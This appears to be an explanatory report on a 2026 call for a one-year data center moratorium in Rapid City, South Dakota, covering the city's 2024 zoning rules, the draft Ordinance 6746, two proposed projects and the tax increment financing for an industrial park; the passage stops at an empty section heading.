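# The call for a one-year data center moratorium in Rapid City, South Dakota

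## What did the Rapid City activists ask for, and why?

In November 2026 Jeff Shelton, a former candidate for the South Dakota legislature, called on Rapid City to halt new data center development for up to one year. Shelton spoke at a West River Alliance for Democracy press conference outside City Hall on a Friday, probably 13 November, judging by the sequence of local news reports. The city was rewriting its 2024 data center rules, and a reported 49.9-megawatt project had raised the question of what a developer could build under the old rules before the rewrite was finished.

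A data center is a building that houses computer servers with their power supply and cooling. Data centers differ enormously in size, and people usually compare them by electric power, measured in megawatts (MW). In this report, a data center's megawatt figure is the most power it can draw at one moment. Earlier in 2026, Rapid City residents had argued over a proposal of about 2 MW; the project that worried Shelton would be about 25 times larger. A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary halt on permits for one kind of development.

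Rapid City, at the eastern edge of the Black Hills, is South Dakota's second-largest city, with about 75,000 residents at the 2020 census. Its mayor is Jason Salamun. The elected Common Council adopts the city's ordinances. The *City Council* entry in Dakota at Home, a state service directory, lists ten representatives, two from each of five wards. Zoning proposals go first to the appointed Planning Commission, which reviews them and makes recommendations to the council.

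### The demand

Shelton called for an "immediate moratorium against new data center development", local reporter Jerry Steinley wrote in *Data centers, TIF concerns heard Friday*. Shelton said the halt would ideally last "up to one year", or until the city's "new proposed guardrails" took effect. Those guardrails are Ordinance 6746, a stricter set of data center rules that the city introduced in September 2026.

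The year was therefore a maximum, and the pause could end sooner if the council adopted the new ordinance. That might not take long. Steinley reported in *Rapid City Mayor proposes guardrails as data center ordinance is developed* that Salamun expected final adoption in March 2027 if the ordinance came up in January as planned, about four months after Shelton spoke. Shelton's wording is less clear about what would happen if a year passed without new rules, but "up to one year" suggests that the halt would lapse anyway.

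The activists wanted to stop permits, even though better rules were on the way, because a 2024 ordinance had made data centers a permitted use in the city's industrial districts. Zoning allows a permitted use by right, which means that a project that meets the written rules gets its building permit without any official or elected body voting on whether the city wants it. Olivia Ryott Glayzer, a resident who works as a software engineer, explained in the opinion piece *Data Centers in Rapid City* that a developer who applied under the 2024 rules could build and would probably not have to follow the stricter ones that came later.

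City officials agreed with Shelton that the city would have a gap in its rules until the new ordinance was finished. Mayor Salamun said that if a data center applied for a building permit now, there was "not much the city could do to stop it". Vicki Fisher, the city's community development director, told the Planning Commission that the existing ordinance contained very few restrictions.

The gap had also grown about a week before the press conference, when the Planning Commission postponed its consideration of Ordinance 6746 until 21 January 2027. Staff wanted more time to present public comments. Shelton accepted that the process takes time and gave that as the reason for requesting a moratorium of up to a year.

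The day before, Mayor Salamun had also proposed a pause, of six months, with a fallback in case the council refused it. Shelton thanked him for speaking out but was pessimistic about the votes, saying that at least six council members would have to agree and that few then did. Kennedy Leara reported in *Rapid City Planning Commission backs data center ordinance over mayor's proposed pause* that the Planning Commission later declined to support the mayor's pause.

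The 49.9 MW project made the matter urgent for Shelton, who said local developers were seeking tax increment financing (TIF) for it. TIF uses the extra property tax from a development to repay the cost of its infrastructure. Shelton also found the project's size suspicious because it is 0.1 MW below a limit in the draft ordinance. The city answered that the developer, Dream Design International, had secured the financing before any data center was considering the site, and that the city had neither received nor approved a building permit for one.

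### Shelton and the alliance

Steinley identified Shelton only as a former legislative candidate. The description fits the Jeff Shelton who ran as a Democrat for the state Senate in District 32, which includes much of downtown and north Rapid City. Critical Report's *Primaries for South Dakota Senate See Four Republican Incumbents Lose Re-Nomination* (2026) lists that candidate as an archaeologist who won the Democratic primary.

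The general election took place on 3 November, ten days before the probable date of the press conference. The South Dakota Secretary of State's *Unofficial Results General Election November 3, 2026* (2026) shows the Republican incumbent, Helene Duhamel, leading Shelton by 302 votes, 3,317 to 3,015, with Shelton on 47.6 percent of the vote.

This was a respectable result for a Democrat in Rapid City. According to NewsBreak's *Nicole Uhre-Balk Becomes First Rapid City Democrat Reelected to SD Legislature* (2026), the party won one of the city's 15 legislative seats that year, a House seat in the same district. Shelton therefore had recent support in part of the city when speaking, but held no public office.

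Much less is known about the alliance. "West River" is the common name for the half of South Dakota west of the Missouri River. Steinley named the group as the host of the press conference but did not describe its members, leaders or funding, or say whether Shelton holds a position in it or only spoke there. It is therefore safer to treat the moratorium call as Shelton's own demand, made at the alliance's event, than as the program of an organization of known size.

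### Four concerns

Shelton gave four reasons for concern about data centers:

- **Water:** the use of gray water (lightly used water that can serve again) and the demand on the local water system.
- **Energy:** the large amount of electricity that a data center needs, and what that could mean for the community.
- **Noise:** the effect of constant operation on nearby neighborhoods.
- **Long-term community impact:** whether the economic benefits justify the demands on infrastructure and the lasting consequences for the city.

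As Steinley reported them, Shelton's concerns included no figures for water use, noise or electricity bills, and Shelton did not claim that a data center would necessarily do harm on any of the four counts. Naming the risks this way may be enough to support a moratorium. Someone asking for time to write rules has to show that the risks are plausible and that the current rules do not deal with them, which is easier than showing that the city should refuse every project.

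The first three concerns also overlap with the city's own agenda, since Ordinance 6746 deals with location, power, water, sewer, noise and vibration. The fourth is harder to write into a zoning code. A city can set a noise limit at a property line, but deciding whether a data center is worth having means weighing jobs, tax revenue and other uses of the land, and permitted-use zoning doesn't require anyone to do that. Glayzer argued for a pause largely because of this fourth concern. Glayzer called data centers necessary infrastructure but doubted that they create enough jobs to justify public financing, and wanted the city to use the time to decide whether to allow them at all.

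### The complaint about the council

Shelton's other argument was about democracy more than data centers. Shelton said that the council had ignored citizens despite their opposition to data centers, and offered three earlier decisions as evidence of a habit:

- In 2023 the council rejected a proposed lease for the Hope Center, a day center for homeless people.
- In 2024 it voted against the community's wishes on citizen seats on the board of the Vision Fund, which puts city sales tax money into public projects.
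- In 2025 came the tax increment financing for the LibertyLand project, which voters ultimately rejected.

An example supports the charge only if the council made a decision and there is some sign that residents wanted something else. LibertyLand meets both conditions because a public vote went against the council's decision. The vote also shows that residents had a way to challenge the council and used it.

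The other two examples are weaker as they stand, because Steinley reported them as Shelton's claims, without vote counts, minutes or any measure of public opinion at the time. The council may not have defied the city by turning down the lease for a homeless day center, since such a center can have local opponents as well as supporters. The Vision Fund dispute is closer to Shelton's theme, because it concerned how much say citizens should have over public money. Shelton's claim that the council went against "community wishes" would still need to be confirmed from the council's records and the public testimony.

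The council had adopted the permissive 2024 data center ordinance, but by mid-November it had not yet voted on Ordinance 6746 or a moratorium, so it had neither accepted nor rejected what residents were now asking for. City staff had reopened the rules partly because of community concern. They held an open house on 14 October that filled two rooms at City Hall. Steinley reported in *Data center ordinance consideration moved to Jan. 21* that it brought in hundreds of survey responses and nearly 1,000 comments.

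That is hard to describe as ignoring people. But the volume of comments also caused the delay, during which the 2024 rules stayed in force and gave the city little control. Residents who wrote in to ask for tighter control had unintentionally prolonged that period. The delay supports Shelton's case for a pause better than the history of the Hope Center lease does.

### Earlier petitions and public opinion

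Opponents in Rapid City had been organizing for at least eight months when Shelton spoke. They first targeted a small project, the proposed Sequitor Edge data center of about 2 MW. In *Updated Information*, Hannah Gray (2026) wrote on 25 February to supporters of a petition that asked officials to deny the project's permits. Gray had added decision makers with closer ties to the project and shared a link to the project plan.

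A second petition, *Keep data centers out of Rapid City, SD*, followed on 10 March and gathered at least 92 signatures. It asked the mayor and two council members to keep data centers out of the city entirely. Its concerns about noise, water and electricity bills resemble Shelton's. It also makes health claims that Shelton's list did not, linking data centers in neighboring states to toxic waste in drinking water, infertility and respiratory illness, but it identifies no facility, study or news report to support them.

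One petition asked the city to refuse a single project, and the other asked it to refuse all of them. That is difficult under permitted-use zoning, which gives the city little discretion to refuse an application that meets the rules. By the autumn, some opponents were seeking changes to the rules themselves. At the November meeting where the Planning Commission postponed Ordinance 6746, commissioners heard that the draft did not go far enough and that the city should consider a moratorium. Shelton's call for a moratorium about a week later took up an idea that others had already raised.

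Speakers at that meeting also showed that some residents opposed data centers altogether, rather than wanting better safeguards. Scott Armstrong told the commissioners that 70 to 80 percent of those at the open house, and sometimes more, had registered disapproval, and that most of the later comments opposed data centers outright. Norma Thompson doubted that any site within the city could be far enough from homes to keep noise and heat from bothering people. One commissioner, Eirik Heikes, agreed that data centers did not suit Rapid City and promised to oppose them.

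Armstrong's percentages describe people who cared enough to attend, and such people are rarely representative of a whole city. Nearly 1,000 comments is a lot for a zoning ordinance, but even if each came from a different person, that would be little more than one resident in a hundred. The figures are good evidence that the public at City Hall was engaged and largely hostile, but they don't show what most residents think.

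National polling suggests that hostility to data centers extends beyond those who turn up. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*, a report on a similar pause in Texas, summarizes the network's exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections. Big majorities of voters opposed having a data center built in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most self-identified Republicans also opposed one in their area, even as they voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Most voters thought artificial intelligence was doing more harm than good, and those voters opposed local data centers, while people who expected AI to help society were more open to them.

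The CBS summary gives no percentages or question wording, so it does not show how strong the opposition was or whether it would soften for a smaller facility or one under strict limits. People may also oppose a data center nearby without supporting a moratorium. If many Republicans dislike data centers but still vote Republican, Shelton's narrow defeat on 3 November is weak evidence of how District 32 would have voted on the pause Shelton proposed ten days later.

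## What do the city's rules allow now, and what would the proposed ordinance change?

The 2024 ordinance sets only two conditions for a data center in Rapid City's light industrial districts, both about utilities. A developer who shows that there is enough electricity, water and sewer capacity can build without a public hearing or a vote. The proposed Ordinance 6746 would ban the largest data centers and let the city decide case by case on at least some of the others.

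### The 2024 ordinance

The December 2024 ordinance covers both the Light Industrial and the Heavy Industrial districts. Zoneomics' *Light Industrial District*, an online copy of one chapter of the zoning code, has the wording for the lighter of the two. The developer has to submit two things with the building permit application:

- documents showing "the ability to obtain adequate electrical capacity supply", as agreed to by the energy provider
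- documents showing the same ability for water supply and sewer capacity, as agreed to by the utility provider

The code, as Zoneomics reproduces it, defines a data center broadly, as any facility or group of facilities that stores applications and data and uses computing and networking equipment to process the data and give people access to it. The definition doesn't mention size, so the code treats a 2 MW building and a 200 MW campus as the same use.

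A data center also has to meet the district's general rules. The lot must be at least 20,000 square feet, and the building normally can't exceed four stories or 45 feet. Buildings must be set back 25 feet from the street and the lot lines, or 50 feet where the side or rear of the lot borders a residential district. These are ordinary industrial setbacks that also apply to bakeries and warehouses.

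The chapter is stricter about some other uses. An indoor shooting range must be soundproof, and it needs a conditional use permit if it is within 250 feet of a residential district. A medical cannabis dispensary must be at least 500 feet from a residential district to count as a permitted use. The council could have set a similar distance or noise rule for data centers in 2024 but did not.

The chapter opens by describing light industry as work that keeps its noise, odor, dust and glare inside an enclosed building. That description looks like a weak basis for refusing a permit to a data center with loud outdoor cooling equipment, though the city might cite it. It states a purpose without setting a decibel limit. Data centers are also not on the code's separate list of uses that must operate in a completely enclosed building.

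The narrow focus on utilities seems to reflect officials' concerns at the time. Citizen Portal's *Planning commission adopts ordinance amendment to define and permit data centers* (2024), an AI-written meeting summary whose publisher warns of possible mistakes, says commissioners asked mainly about water and long-term demand. Citizen Portal's *Committee approves ordinance language to permit data centers in industrial zones* (2024), a summary of the same kind, reports that Vicki Fisher, the community development director, said the change responded to interest from a potential developer. Committee members stressed possible gains in tax revenue.

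### How a developer gets a permit

Someone building under the 2024 ordinance would go through roughly these steps:

1. Find a site in an industrial district. Land with other zoning would need a rezoning, which requires a council vote.
2. Get the energy provider to agree that it can supply enough electricity, and the water and sewer provider to agree that it has enough capacity.
3. Apply for a building permit, attaching the proof of capacity and plans that meet the district's rules.
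4. Wait while city staff check the application with the utilities. In 2024 commissioners also urged staff to consult Ellsworth, the nearby Air Force base.
5. Receive the permit from the Building Official, a member of the city's staff.
6. Build, pass inspections and obtain a certificate of occupancy before anyone uses the building.

The city has broad discretion only at the first step, if the land needs rezoning. After that, staff check the application against written rules. They can reject it if proof of capacity is missing, if the building is too tall or too close to the lot line, or if the plans violate the building code. The developer can then fix the problem and apply again.

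A developer who can't meet a zoning rule can ask for a variance, which is permission to depart from it. The code, as Zoneomics reproduces it, makes a variance hard to get. Two-thirds of the Planning Commission, sitting as the Board of Adjustment, must approve it, and a hardship that is economic or that the applicant created can't justify it.

Mayor Salamun's remark that there is "not much the city could do" to stop a data center is therefore mostly right, but the capacity requirement is an exception. A large data center may need more electricity than the local utility can spare, and the application is incomplete without the provider's agreement. According to both 2024 meeting summaries, staff would withhold a permit until studies confirmed the supply.

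The energy provider mainly decides whether to supply a data center with electricity, and it may welcome a large new customer. The city has more influence over water and sewer where its own system serves the site, because the developer then needs the city's agreement. Even there, the city would need a reason related to capacity to refuse service, so a council that simply disliked data centers would have trouble denying one water if the system had plenty.

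The wording also requires the ability to obtain capacity, which is easier to show than existing capacity. A signed agreement to build a new power line or water main would probably be enough. Neither condition covers noise, vibration or closeness to homes, so a developer with a power contract and a cooling system that used little water would meet both even if the building was loud.

According to the committee summary, Fisher said staff would ask the council for a moratorium if several data centers applied at once and their combined demand threatened the water supply. Staff made a similar point a few days earlier, according to the Planning Commission summary. If the summaries are accurate, officials saw a moratorium as a possible safeguard when they wrote the 2024 ordinance, but they expected to need it for a water shortage, not a rewrite of the rules.

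### What Ordinance 6746 would change

On 2 September, Espinoza (2026) reported in *Rapid City officials drafting ordinance barring hyperscale data centers* that the mayor and other officials were considering an ordinance to give the city oversight of future data centers. The city introduced Ordinance 6746 eight days later.

The draft's main limits are a ban on "hyperscale" data centers, meaning those that use more than 50 MW of electricity or more than 10,000 gallons of water a day, and additional review for other facilities (News Radio KOTA, *Rapid City Residents Voice Concerns Over Proposed Data Center Regulations*, 2026). The table compares the draft, as local reporters described it in the autumn, with the rules now in force in a light industrial district.

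| Subject | 2024 ordinance | Draft of Ordinance 6746 |
|---|---|---|
| Size classes | None | Several types, with hyperscale as the largest |
| Upper limit | None | Ban above 50 MW or above 10,000 gallons of water a day |
| Approval | Building permit from city staff | Conditional use permit for some data centers |
| Power, water and sewer | Proof of capacity | Restrictions on power and water use, plus sewer requirements |
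| Distance from homes | Ordinary yards: 25 feet, or 50 feet beside a residential district | A setback from residential neighborhoods |
| Noise | No data center limit | New limits |
| Vibration | No data center limit | New requirements |

News Radio KOTA and Steinley don't give the draft's decibel limit, vibration standard or setback distance. They also don't say where the smaller size classes begin and end, although residents commented on where the city should allow "large-scale" and "micro" data centers. The ordinance's strictness will depend on these details. A lenient noise limit would add little to the 2024 rules, but a very long setback could rule out most of the city's industrial land.

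For data centers below 50 MW, the conditional use permit is probably the most important change, because it would let the city decide whether to approve a project. The developer would have to submit a site plan and an operations plan, which covers matters such as working hours, equipment, hazardous materials and the number of employees. Residents who doubt that data centers create many jobs could therefore question the employee figure before the city approved the project.

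The Planning Commission would then hold a public hearing. Under the code, commissioners are to consider noise, pollution, traffic, the availability of utilities and the city's comprehensive plan. They can refuse the permit or attach conditions to it, and anyone can appeal their decision to the council within seven days. If the developer doesn't finish the project within two years, the permit normally expires.

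Commissioners would still have to base their decision on those criteria, not on whether people like data centers. But most of the objections that residents raised in the autumn fall under at least one of the criteria, and the 2024 ordinance provides no hearing at which to raise them.

### Where the 1,000-foot setback comes from

Shelton said at the November press conference that a 49.9 MW data center "would only have construction limits of 1,000 feet from residential homes". The light industrial chapter has no such rule for data centers. The only 1,000-foot distance in its list of permitted uses is the one required between cannabis dispensaries and schools.

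News Radio KOTA's *Rapid City to Host Public Open House on Proposed Data Center Regulations* (2026) lists setbacks from residential neighborhoods among the standards that the draft would add to the 2024 rules, so Shelton's 1,000-foot figure very probably comes from the draft. The confusion is understandable, because Shelton went straight from that figure to the draft's power limit and then to the weakness of the 2024 ordinance.

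If Shelton meant the current rules, the mistake weakens Shelton's own case, because a developer who applied now in a light industrial district could put a data center 50 feet, not 1,000 feet, from the edge of a residential district.

A long setback could also put the nearest homes outside the area where the city mails notices. For a conditional use permit, the city mails them to the owners of property next to the site or within 250 feet of it. If the nearest house were 1,000 feet away, its owner might get no letter and would have to rely on the sign at the site or the newspaper announcement. Noise can travel farther than 250 feet, so the council may want to widen the mailing area for data centers.

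### Three data centers under both sets of rules

Three hypothetical data centers on similar industrial lots draw 2 MW, 49.9 MW and 50.1 MW, and each uses less than 10,000 gallons of water a day.

Under the 2024 zoning ordinance, all three follow the same steps regardless of size, and none needs a hearing. The energy provider's agreement would be harder to get for the two large ones.

The draft would ban the 50.1 MW facility, and the city couldn't grant it a variance because the code forbids variances for uses that a district excludes. The 49.9 MW facility would avoid the ban but would probably need a conditional use permit, which the Planning Commission could refuse.

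It is less clear how the draft would treat the 2 MW facility. News Radio KOTA wrote that data centers too small to be banned would face additional review, while Steinley wrote that the draft would require special permits "in some instances". A small data center might therefore still get its permit from staff if it met the new standards for noise, water and distance.

Staying 0.1 MW below the draft's 50 MW limit would get a 49.9 MW project a hearing, but would not guarantee it a permit. It would gain the developer nothing under the 2024 ordinance, which has no megawatt limit. The 50 MW limit therefore matters less to such a project than Shelton's suspicion about the number suggests. A developer who chose 49.9 MW because of the draft was presumably planning for the possibility of having to follow it.

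Any fixed limit gives developers a reason to build just below it, and neighbors wouldn't notice the difference between a 49.9 MW data center and a 50.1 MW one. Growth after approval may be a bigger problem. The code requires a new hearing when a project with a conditional use permit adds more than 20 percent to its floor area, but a data center can draw more power in the same building by installing denser equipment. The Planning Commission could address this by including a megawatt cap in the permit.

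A developer might also try to split one large project into two facilities of 49.9 MW each. The current definition covers a "group of facilities", which would help the city count them together if the new ordinance keeps that phrase.

The city's draft sets a fairly low threshold for "hyperscale", at 50 MW. The South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a memo for state lawmakers, notes that the term has no uniform definition and that the International Energy Agency starts at 100 MW. South Dakota has no hyperscale data center in operation. The largest data center running in the state is a 30 MW cryptocurrency facility in Sully County, so a 49.9 MW data center in Rapid City would be considerably bigger than any the state has now but would not count as hyperscale under the draft.

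The water limit may stop more projects than the power limit. It allows 10,000 gallons a day, or 3.65 million gallons a year, and most data centers use more than 10 million gallons a year, according to the memo. If that figure is right, the draft would ban many data centers well below 50 MW unless they changed how they cool their equipment.

Closed-loop cooling, which recycles its water, is one way to stay under the water limit. But according to the memo, it can raise electricity demand by more than 20 percent. Switching to it could push a data center designed to draw 42 MW over the 50 MW limit, so a developer would have to plan for both limits together.

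### The state law on local control

City officials told residents that a recently approved state law made the proposed changes possible. News Radio KOTA did not name the law, but the description fits Senate Bill 135, which supporters call the Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens. Governor Larry Rhoden signed it on 24 March 2026. Thompson (2026) explained in *South Dakota passes 'Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens'* that it does three main things:

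- It makes data centers with a peak demand of 10 MW or more pay for any increase in electricity rates that they cause.
- It adds rules on water use.
- It prohibits the state from limiting local governments' authority to regulate or ban data centers.

Only the last of these is about the city's zoning, and as Thompson describes it, it protects authority that local governments already have. Rapid City's 2024 ordinance regulated data centers before the law existed, so officials may have given the law too much credit when they said it made the changes possible. The law is still useful because it would make it harder for a developer to argue that state policy overrides a local ban.

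That protection has limits, because a future legislature could repeal the law and the city must still follow its own procedures when it changes the zoning code. But the law does make local rules more important, because the same legislature rejected a one-year statewide moratorium and left cities and counties to decide for themselves.

Rhoden signed a companion measure, House Bill 1038, on the same day. It lets the state Public Utilities Commission review the actual usage of data centers with a peak demand of at least 10 MW, at the data centers' expense. Both laws' 10 MW provisions would cover a 49.9 MW facility but not a 2 MW one.

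### The open house and the survey

More than 150 residents came to the October open house, where planning staff presented the draft and handed out a survey. Water use was one of the main concerns. News Radio KOTA also reported that several people wanted the draft to keep conditional use permits, because these give the public a say before a major project goes ahead.

The city had received nearly 940 survey responses by the 2 November deadline, according to News Radio KOTA's *Rapid City Planning Commission Delays Data Center Ordinance Until January* (2026). The responses covered water, power, sewer capacity, noise, vibration and where data centers of different sizes should go.

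People chose whether to answer the survey, which makes it poor for some purposes but good for finding out what residents worry about and where they find the draft unclear. A single comment that points out a loophole is useful to the people writing the ordinance, even if nobody else mentions it.

The responses aren't a reliable measure of how many residents oppose data centers because, like the people at the open house, the respondents chose to take part. If the city had picked 940 people at random and all of them had answered, the result would probably have been within about 3 percentage points of the figure for the whole city. That margin can't be calculated for volunteers, and collecting more responses in the same way wouldn't solve the problem.

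Armstrong's figure of 70 to 80 percent disapproval could depend heavily on who attended. If opponents of data centers were three times as likely as other residents to attend, an evenly split city would produce a room with 75 percent opponents, the middle of Armstrong's range. If both groups were equally likely to attend, the same 75 percent would suggest that the city was largely opposed. Nobody measured how likely each group was to attend, so the figure is compatible with both cases.

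Armstrong also told the Planning Commission that the community would not be comfortable with data centers under any restrictions. The support for conditional use permits suggests that some residents did care about the details of the rules. The two views may conflict less than they seem to, since someone who would prefer no data centers can still want a public hearing on any that a developer proposes.

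The number of responses led to the draft ordinance being postponed to 21 January. The Planning Commission had already put it off to 5 November to allow for revisions and public input. Staff plan to use the extra time to revise the ordinance and then take more public comments, so the limits in the draft could change before a vote.

After the Planning Commission reports, the ordinance goes to the council. Under the zoning code, the council has 60 days from the public hearing to decide on an amendment. If the hearing is on 21 January, the deadline would be 22 March, which fits the mayor's forecast of final adoption in March. Until then the 2024 ordinance remains in force, unless the council agrees to a pause or to the mayor's alternate ordinance.

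## Which data centers are planned, and what public money is involved?

Sequitor Edge, a company that builds small regional data centers, plans a 2 MW facility in Rapid City. Shelton described a second project, of 49.9 MW, that nobody has publicly announced. Both appear to involve the Black Hills Industrial Center, an industrial park that Dream Design International is developing in southeast Rapid City. The disputed public money is the tax increment financing for the park's roads, water mains and other infrastructure.

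| | Sequitor Edge | 49.9 MW project |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Sequitor Edge | No named company; critics link it to Dream Design |
| Site | About 10 acres in the Black Hills Industrial Center | Apparently the same industrial park |
| Power | 2 MW at first, up to 10 MW later | 49.9 MW, according to critics |
| Reported cost | $52 million | Unknown |
| Promised jobs | Three | Unknown |
| Building permit in mid-November 2026 | None | None |

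### Sequitor Edge

Elevate Rapid City made Sequitor Edge's plans public on 11 February 2026 in *Sequitor Edge Expands Services to Rapid City* (2026). Elevate, a public-private organization that promotes economic development in the Black Hills, put Sequitor in touch with Dream Design to help choose a site. The facility would be an edge data center, a small one placed near its users to shorten delays. Sequitor expects its customers to include manufacturers, health care providers, banks and defense-related businesses. It promised three full-time jobs paying an average of $100,000 a year.

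The first building would cover 30,000 square feet and serve businesses within 100 miles, KOTA Radio reported. It would start at 2 MW, and the company could expand it to 10 MW. Its closed-loop cooling system would need about 20,000 gallons of water. *Sequitor Edge*, an entry in Baxtel's trade directory, describes a similar amount as a one-time fill, while the draft ordinance's limit is 10,000 gallons a day.

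Reports differ on whether the project is going ahead. Sequitor expected to close on the land in March and start building by late summer. In mid-October, News Radio KOTA wrote that the company was still moving ahead with the $52 million project. A few weeks later, Glayzer wrote that the facility "would have created" three jobs, as if Sequitor had dropped it. Baxtel lists the site as both "planned" and "under construction", with an opening in 2027 and expansions through 2029.

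The city told Shelton that it had no permit application for any data center, so it has none from Sequitor. The "under construction" label is therefore very probably wrong, at least for the building itself, and the project has missed its late-summer start. Neither Sequitor nor the city has announced a cancellation, so the project seems to be only delayed. Because it has no permit, a moratorium could stop it as well as the larger project.

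### The 49.9 MW project

The public evidence for the larger project comes mainly from Shelton's remarks at the press conference and Glayzer's opinion piece. Glayzer wrote of a "recent 49.9MW data center proposal tied to Dream Design" that was seeking TIF money for construction-related costs. Neither named a company that would own or operate the facility, or cited an application, a site plan or a letter from a utility.

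The city neither confirmed nor denied the project in its reply. It said the TIF came "before a data center was considering this site", which suggests that one has considered the site since. That could be Sequitor, whose 10 acres are in the same industrial park. Mayor Salamun also did not name a project when he proposed a pause.

Critics had been expecting more than one data center for some time. The Black Hills Clean Water Alliance, an environmental group, warned that a proposal could bring two to the industrial park. It estimated that together they would need at least as much power as 14 percent of Rapid City's households. That is roughly 5 MW, assuming about 31,000 households with typical American consumption. The group apparently had in mind something much smaller than a 49.9 MW facility, so its warning is weak evidence for the project that Shelton described.

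The project could still exist without a permit application, because a developer has to reach an agreement with the energy provider before applying, and those talks can be private. The exact figure of 49.9 MW also suggests that somebody has seen a document or spoken to someone involved. The project is best treated as a specific, plausible allegation, which a TIF application, a request to the electricity provider or a statement from Dream Design could confirm.

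### How tax increment financing works

South Dakota has allowed TIF since 1978, and 277 districts are active, according to the South Dakota Department of Revenue's *Tax Increment Financing Annual Report* (2025). A district works like this:

1. The council draws a boundary around some land, creates a tax increment district there by resolution and approves a plan that lists the costs to repay.
2. The taxable value of the property at the start becomes the base.
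3. Owners build on the land and its value rises. The increment is the difference between the new value and the base.
4. The city, county and school district go on receiving the tax on the base. The tax on the increment goes into a special fund that repays the listed costs.
5. The district ends when the fund has repaid those costs, or after 20 years. The city, county and school district then share the tax on the full value.

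The Rapid City Public Library's *Tax Increment Financing Information* describes a version in which the city sells bonds to pay for the work and uses the increment to pay them off. In the version Glayzer describes, the developer pays first and the fund reimburses the developer. If the development fails, the investors or the city may lose money on the bonds, whereas a developer who paid in advance may never get all the money back.

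The city, county and school district all go without the tax on the increment while a TIF district lasts. South Dakota normally counts local property tax when it works out how much aid a school district needs. For an industrial TIF district, it leaves the increment out of the calculation, according to the Department of Revenue, so state aid makes up for the school district's missing tax. Taxpayers across South Dakota therefore bear part of the cost of an industrial TIF district in Rapid City.

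TIF can cover a wide range of costs. The South Dakota Department of Revenue's fact sheet *Tax Increment Financing* (2024) gives streets, sewers, water lines and infrastructure for new industrial sites as examples. The state's TIF statute also lists buildings, equipment, land grading, interest and professional fees, and it lets a council make grants to stimulate the economy.

### A data center in numbers

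Suppose a developer builds a data center on land with a taxable value of $200,000, and the finished building raises that value to $20.2 million. Assume a combined property tax rate of 1.5 percent, a round figure for illustration, since actual rates vary by year and property type.

The land brings in $3,000 a year in property tax before construction and $303,000 afterward. The city, county and school district keep sharing the original $3,000, and the other $300,000 goes into the TIF fund. If the listed infrastructure cost $3 million, the fund would repay it in 10 years, excluding interest. The public bodies would then share the full $303,000.

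Whether they have lost $3 million by that point depends on what would have happened without TIF. If the developer would have built anyway, they have given up $300,000 a year for a decade. If the land would have stayed empty, they have given up nothing and will gain $300,000 a year once the district ends, less the cost of serving the site. Supporters of TIF usually assume the second case and critics the first, and either is difficult to prove for a particular project.

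Servers generally wouldn't add to these figures, because South Dakota's ordinary property tax doesn't apply to business equipment that isn't part of a building. If the data center in the example held $30 million of servers, its annual property tax would still be $303,000. Cooling and electrical systems that are permanently part of the building are more likely to be taxed.

This matters for data centers because much of their cost is equipment. Sequitor's reported $52 million would bring in $780,000 a year at the assumed rate if all of it were taxable, but $300,000 if only $20 million were taxable land and building. News Radio KOTA didn't give a breakdown, so the actual amount could be higher or lower than $300,000.

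The state can still collect sales or use tax when a company buys servers. In 2026 the legislature considered tax breaks for data centers, and a committee rejected one bill 9 to 3, according to PBS's *South Dakota Focus*. House Speaker Jon Hansen, who opposed the bill, saw no need to "give away tax breaks to big tech". A city can grant tax increment financing (TIF) without a new state law, which may be why TIF has become the main subject of debate about public money in Rapid City.

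### Tax Increment District 86

The TIF district for the Black Hills Industrial Center is number 86. The Planning Commission approved it on 21 April 2022, and the city created it on 17 May. It reaches its 20-year limit in 2042.

At the time, Dream Design instead had a battery maker, Aesir Technologies, in mind as a tenant. The Rapid City Journal's *City planning commission approves next steps in three major projects* reported that the two companies had announced the park together. Aesir planned a 600,000-square-foot factory that could bring as many as 1,500 jobs. The rest of the park would serve high-tech and agricultural businesses, using its rail line.

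The tax increment financing (TIF) plan that went to the Planning Commission covered about 900 acres and up to $78 million in costs, up from an earlier estimate of about $46 million. Commissioner Karen Bulman called it "an aggressive TIF". City staff expected the district's taxable value to rise from about $1 million to $500 million, enough to repay the costs within 20 years. The city might eventually have had to pay for about $11 million of the work itself, mostly water mains and a booster station.

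The state's current record gives a much lower anticipated cost of $14,704,052, with a base of $235,472 and a 2025 value of $2,828,946. It also describes a smaller piece of land, no more than about 320 acres, so it may cover only part of the original plan. Neither the newspaper nor the state explains the difference, and the actual public commitment to the district may be less than a fifth of the $78 million figure.

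The 2025 value minus the base gives an increment of $2,593,474. At the assumed 1.5 percent, that produces about $39,000 a year, which is very little compared with $14.7 million. The increment is also too small for a huge battery factory to be standing on the land in the state's record, because the factory would have raised the value much further.

The district would need about $920,000 a year for 16 years to repay $14.7 million by 2042, even without interest. That would require an average increment of about $61 million, 24 times the present one. A Sequitor building with a taxable value of $20 million would contribute roughly $4.5 million over 15 years, less than a third of the cost. A 49.9 MW data center would presumably be worth several times as much as that building and could repay the full amount well before 2042.

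Dream Design therefore has a financial reason to want a large, valuable building in the park, whether or not its occupant asks for public money. This makes the critics' account more plausible, but it doesn't show that the company is planning a data center, because the same reason would apply to a factory.

Critics have made two main complaints about the district's cost. Glayzer asked whether fewer than a dozen jobs could justify losing "two decades of tax revenue". The district can last at most twenty years, and it can end sooner if the data center is more valuable. The Black Hills Clean Water Alliance warned that taxpayers might have to pay if projects in the park failed. But in 2022 the Planning Commission required the developer's agreement to hold Dream Design responsible for any shortfall in the project plan. If the final agreement kept that condition, the company bears most of the risk.

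### Shelton's charge of misapplication

Shelton called the use of TIF a "misapplication of the TIF process" that was creating an opportunity for a data center. The city replied that the financing came first. The council did create the district more than two years before it passed the 2024 data center ordinance, and almost four years before Sequitor announced its plans.

The city also seems to be acting within the law so far. The Department of Revenue lists infrastructure for new industrial sites as an example of a TIF project. If the fund pays for a water main and a data center later connects to it, that isn't a misuse of the money. Rapid City's zoning code also allows data centers on industrial land.

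The fund can pay only for costs in the district's plan, and the state's summary of District 86 mentions a water main, a booster station, streets, grading, utilities, drainage and traffic signals. If Dream Design wanted the fund to cover part of a data center building, the council would probably have to amend the plan or create a new district, and either would require a public decision. The city didn't say in its reply whether anyone has asked for this, and Shelton and Glayzer offered no document showing that anyone had.

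Shelton's charge is stronger as an argument about policy. The state record for District 86 lists an estimated 2,000 jobs and includes "value added Ag" as a public benefit. If the park fills with data centers that each employ a handful of people, the public will have helped pay for something different from what the council approved in 2022, even if no one broke a rule. That would be a good reason to make future TIF agreements depend on the type of tenant or the number of jobs.

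### The LibertyLand vote

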